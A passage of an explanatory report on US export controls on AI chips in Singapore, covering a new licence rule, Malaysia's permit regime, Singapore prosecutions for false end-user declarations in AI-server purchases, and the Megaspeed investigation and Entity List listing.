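| A Singapore company ships a B300 server to a Malaysian company | Not required | Required |
| A Singapore company sells a B300 server to another local company | Not required | Required |
| A Singapore company ships an H100 server to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | Required | Not required if the seller meets the reporting requirements |
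| A Singapore data centre starts renting 500 B300s to a Chinese AI developer | Not required | Required |

### Criticism, reply and talks

BIS criticised governments as well as companies. It promised to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and said they could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. The rule did much of what the leaders of the House Select Committee had wanted in January 2025, when they asked for strict licensing of such countries.

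In their joint statement, the Singapore ministries called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law. They said they were consulting affected companies and discussing "trusted access" to chips with the US authorities. Tham reports that the prime minister expected any loss of transshipment business to be manageable and was more concerned about access to chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. The prime minister repeated that the government could facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips.

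Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also complained that the police had repeatedly asked the US authorities since September 2025 for help in getting information from Super Micro, the American server maker, but had received little. The prime minister made the point more mildly on 24 November, telling reporters in Canberra that not all the information Singapore had requested was forthcoming. Singapore has an interest in stressing this, but the difficulty is real because its police can obtain a local buyer's declarations, while the American supplier holds its own record of what the buyer told it and what it shipped.

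The two governments were already talking when the rule came out. On 16 November Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said the governments had agreed to keep communicating about the continuing investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The next day Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for users in Singapore to keep their access to American technology.

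On 23 November the US moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. A day later Singapore's prime minister described a possible division of labour in which Singapore would share information and work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Straits Times, 2026). He gave no details of how American officials would operate in Singapore or what a company could refuse. He also acknowledged that Singapore did not have full information on where the chips ended up.

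Debets (2026) writes in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a Business Times opinion article of 3 December, that shipments were stalling while suppliers and buyers checked their paperwork. Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, though the government said those reports were unconfirmed.

### Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's list

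Malaysia had taken a different approach before the American rule. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving in transit US-origin high-performance AI chips would need a Malaysian permit. The ministry used the catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires traders to give 30 days' notice before moving certain unlisted goods. It said it was still considering whether to add the chips to its regular control list.

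Malaysia thus made a chip's American origin relevant under its own law, which Singapore's list does not do. If a B300 server goes from Singapore to Malaysia and then to a third country, the exporter probably needs no permit for the first leg but does need one for the second. Malaysian officials can then act on a missing permit without enforcing the EAR.

The permit rule did not exempt Malaysia from the American licence requirement. Sixteen months after announcing the rule, Malaysia was on the same BIS list of five countries as Singapore. Washington may have doubted how well Malaysia enforced the rule, or been more worried about rented computing power, which a permit for moving chips does not control. Either way, Singapore could not count on an exemption if it adopted the same rule.

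Singapore's official statements in November 2026 contain no proposal to amend the Act or to add an entry for AI chips. Singapore Customs gives the 2025 Order as the latest update to the list on its legislation page, though it refers elsewhere to a 2026 Order. The minister could add AI chips by order at any time.

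## The AI-server investigations since 2025

Between February 2025 and November 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged five people and six companies over purchases of AI servers. They mainly allege that buyers lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. None of the defendants is charged under the SGCA.

### How the alleged scheme worked

According to prosecutors, Singapore companies ordered servers from suppliers such as Dell and Super Micro and gave false assurances about who would use or hold them. The servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Because US licence requirements depend partly on the user, a buyer that admitted it was a middleman would probably have had to identify its own customer, and might have lost the sale.

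It is not publicly known where the servers went after that. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said in March 2025 that the servers probably contained items under US export controls and that investigators were trying to find out whether Malaysia was the final destination (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). In their statements on the charges, the police do not allege that any of the servers reached China.

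The fraud charges do not depend on the servers' final destination. If a company told Dell it would use the servers itself while planning to sell them, the statement was false whether they ended up in Johor or Beijing.

### The tip-off and the first charges

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Shanmugam said no foreign government had asked for the investigation. After the raids of February 2025, the Commercial Affairs Department was investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

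On 27 February prosecutors charged Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national, with one count of fraud each. Wei and Woon worked for the Aperia group, which sold computing services. Li allegedly controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life.

A week later the prosecutors added a charge against each man. They told the court that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, were collecting bank records and were seeking help from foreign law enforcement agencies. They asked to keep all three in custody for another eight days. Li's lawyer objected that the requests to banks and foreign agencies had nothing to do with Li. The prosecutors argued that there was a risk of collusion, and the judge granted the extension, Chua reports.

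On 13 March prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, or about S$520 million at the time (Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*). Most of the current charges came more than a year later, so the figure may not cover every purchase now in dispute.

### The Aperia cases

The next defendant was Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer. On 2 April 2026 prosecutors accused Lim of conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell by claiming that Aperia International would be the end user of its servers. The supplier in that charge was the Singapore branch of a Dell company, so the police could look for at least some of the records in Singapore.

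Prosecutors expanded the case in July. They now allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus by claiming that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user. Wei, Woon and Lim each face eight fraud charges, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Three Aperia companies also face fraud charges: five for Aperia International, two for Aperia Cloud Services (II) and one for A-Speed Infotech.

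Prosecutors also added money-laundering charges. Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million in personal bank accounts, including about S$1 million from crime. Wei allegedly received about S$5.8 million, including S$3.2 million from crime, and put another S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million. The alleged criminal proceeds total roughly S$43 million, or about 8% of the value of the transactions described in court in 2025.

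The police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and issued an order that prevents the sale of the house. Some headlines incorrectly said they had seized S$56 million in assets.

*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei and the three companies intend to contest all the charges. Their lawyers said the transactions had required compliance with the rules of several countries, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. US rules changed during this period, and BIS had set new performance thresholds for chips only weeks before the first alleged offences. But a change in the thresholds does not explain a false answer about who would use a server. The defence would have a stronger argument if the term "end user" was unclear, for instance because a cloud company can own a server that its customers use remotely.

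The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the companies for 14 August 2026. The police and the home ministry mentioned no verdicts when they described the cases that November.

### Luxuriate Your Life

Li's case belongs to the same investigation, but the police do not describe him as part of the Aperia conspiracy. His two fraud charges concern only Super Micro. In November 2023 he allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that Luxuriate would keep the servers it bought and lease them to others. The police say he actually controlled Luxuriate.

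Because an honest leasing company would own the servers without being their main user, the alleged lie differed from Aperia's. It concerned who would hold the servers and what Li's position was.

Li is also charged with fraudulent trading, which means knowingly taking part in running a company for a fraudulent purpose. Another charge is for helping someone gain unauthorised access to a different company's bank account, allegedly to move money for Luxuriate Your Life. The last is for helping a director of the company that held the account, or of another company, to neglect their duties. Luxuriate Your Life faces two fraud charges.

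### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, both Singapore companies. The companies, which also face charges, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about one a week, averaging 22 servers each.

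AsiaOne describes the charges as consenting to fraud in one place and as acquiring the benefits of crime in another. The second description fits better, because CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi allegedly consented to money laundering by the two companies, and the maximum penalty AsiaOne gives is the one for money laundering.

In this case, the alleged criminal proceeds are the servers themselves. If Aperia International obtained a server by deceiving its supplier, another company can commit an offence by acquiring that server with reasonable grounds to believe it came from crime. Prosecutors can therefore pursue later buyers who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro.

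The 41 sales could also help prove the original fraud. If Aperia International promised to use particular servers itself and then sold them to Superphi, the invoices are evidence that the promise was false. Prosecutors would still have to show that Aperia was planning the sale when it made the promise. All this evidence could be in Singapore.

### Fraud, money laundering and the Act

The fraud charges are under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers false representations connected with contracts for goods or services. In outline, prosecutors must prove three things:

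- The accused made a representation that was untrue or misleading.
- The accused knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading.
- The accused acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier lost money, which matters because Dell and the other suppliers were presumably paid in full. The defence could still argue that a buyer who paid the asking price had no dishonest intention. Prosecutors could reply that the buyer lied to get servers that the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell.

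The maximum penalties differ widely. The table lists them for an individual on each charge and, for comparison, for exporting without a permit under the Act.

| Offence | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine | Individuals charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | 20 years | No fixed limit | Wei, Woon, Lim, Li |
| Money laundering | 10 years | S$500,000 | Wei, Woon, Lim, Shi |
| Fraudulent trading | 7 years | S$15,000 | Li |
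| Unauthorised access to a bank account | 2 years | S$5,000 | Li |
| Helping a director neglect their duties | 12 months | S$5,000 | Li |
| Exporting strategic goods without a permit (first offence) | 2 years | S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater | None |

The maximum prison term for fraud is ten times that for a first offence under the Act, but the Act's fines can be very large. If the whole US$390 million had been for listed servers exported without permits, the maximum fines would have totalled US$1.17 billion.

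### Why nobody faces a charge under the Act

The police and the home ministry do not explain in their statements on these cases why there are no charges under the Act. Shanmugam came closest in March 2025, when he said false representations made in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence under Singapore law. That explains why prosecutors could bring fraud charges, but not why they brought no other charges. The text of the Act suggests several possible reasons, though these are inferences.

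The servers may not have been strategic goods. The police have not named the chips, and a server can be under US controls without exceeding Singapore's limit for computers of 70 weighted teraflops. Nvidia lists the A100, which the US has restricted since 2022, at 9.7 teraflops for 64-bit arithmetic. If only the chip's general arithmetic units count, a server with eight A100s scores 8 × 9.7 × 0.9 = 69.8, just under the limit, even at the higher weight of 0.9. A server with eight H100s probably exceeds it.

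If the servers were on the list, the exporter may have had a permit. Lying to Customs to get one would be a separate offence under the Act, but prosecutors have not charged anyone with that either.

The defendants also may not have been the exporters. Aperia International allegedly sold 917 servers to two other Singapore companies, and a sale within Singapore is not an export. To prove an export offence, prosecutors would need to know who sent each server out of the country and what was in it. For the fraud charges, they need to know what the buyer told the supplier and whether it was true.

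Prosecutors may also have preferred the offence with the longer prison term. They could still add charges under the Act, since Singapore Customs has been part of the investigation from the start.

### Megaspeed

The same investigation covers Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that calls itself an Nvidia cloud partner. Its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). That is almost 12 times the value of the transactions in the fraud case, although the import figure alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. Megaspeed is not among the six companies that Singapore has charged.

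In February 2025 the police and Customs began investigating Megaspeed and the people who controlled it over possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

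The United States had started earlier, in 2024, when the Department of Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement on 16 November 2026 (US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

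BIS agents checked Megaspeed's premises on 24 June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. Singapore says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed then. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months.

The US departments call the visit an "enforcement action" carried out with Singapore law enforcement officials, while the home ministry calls it a voluntary check. The ministry's description fits the legal position better, since BIS has no search powers in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. In the joint statement, the departments announced no charges against the company, but said US prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

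Singapore police interviewed Huang on the day of the check and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the possible false declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

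Huang sometimes had more influence at Megaspeed than her formal position suggested. Liang writes that she was a director only from March to November 2023, but the home ministry says she was chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers when the police investigated her. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people despite the finding about Huang. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

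### Evidence in other countries

To check what a Singapore company declared, the police may need delivery records from Malaysia, documents from any later destination, and the American supplier's records. The home ministry says Singapore asked the United States and other countries for such information.

The ministry's complaint about limited help over Super Micro arose from the Megaspeed investigation. The police and the Attorney-General's Chambers raised the matter with the US authorities on 7 July 2025, two weeks after the check at Megaspeed. Later requests went to the Justice Department and the FBI. Four days after the ministry complained, the US departments issued a joint statement that did not respond to the complaint.

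This may help explain why prosecutors have charged the Aperia companies and not Megaspeed. Records of resales within Singapore could show that Aperia was not the end user. In Megaspeed's case, the ministry says the question is whether servers left Malaysia, which the police cannot answer from Singapore records alone. Shanmugam anticipated this problem in March 2025, when he said that no country could deal with an international chain of events by itself. This explanation is an inference, and investigators may have other reasons for waiting.

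### The Entity List entry

On 23 November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still under way, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The others include Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, and related companies in Malaysia and Thailand. They also include Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries.

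BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced computing products. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had taken place. A committee from several US departments made the decision, and it did not need the proof that a criminal court would require. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne goes further than the BIS rule, saying that US authorities allege Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

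BIS will normally refuse licences to supply the seven companies. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, spare parts and software. It does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it already has.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls. On 15 November it said that it conducted a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Three days earlier, its chairman, Tan Yong Pong, had announced that an American law firm would check the company's compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs. If the firm, which is working for Megaspeed, can match that inventory to purchase records and inspect the machines, it could establish how many of the chips the company still has.
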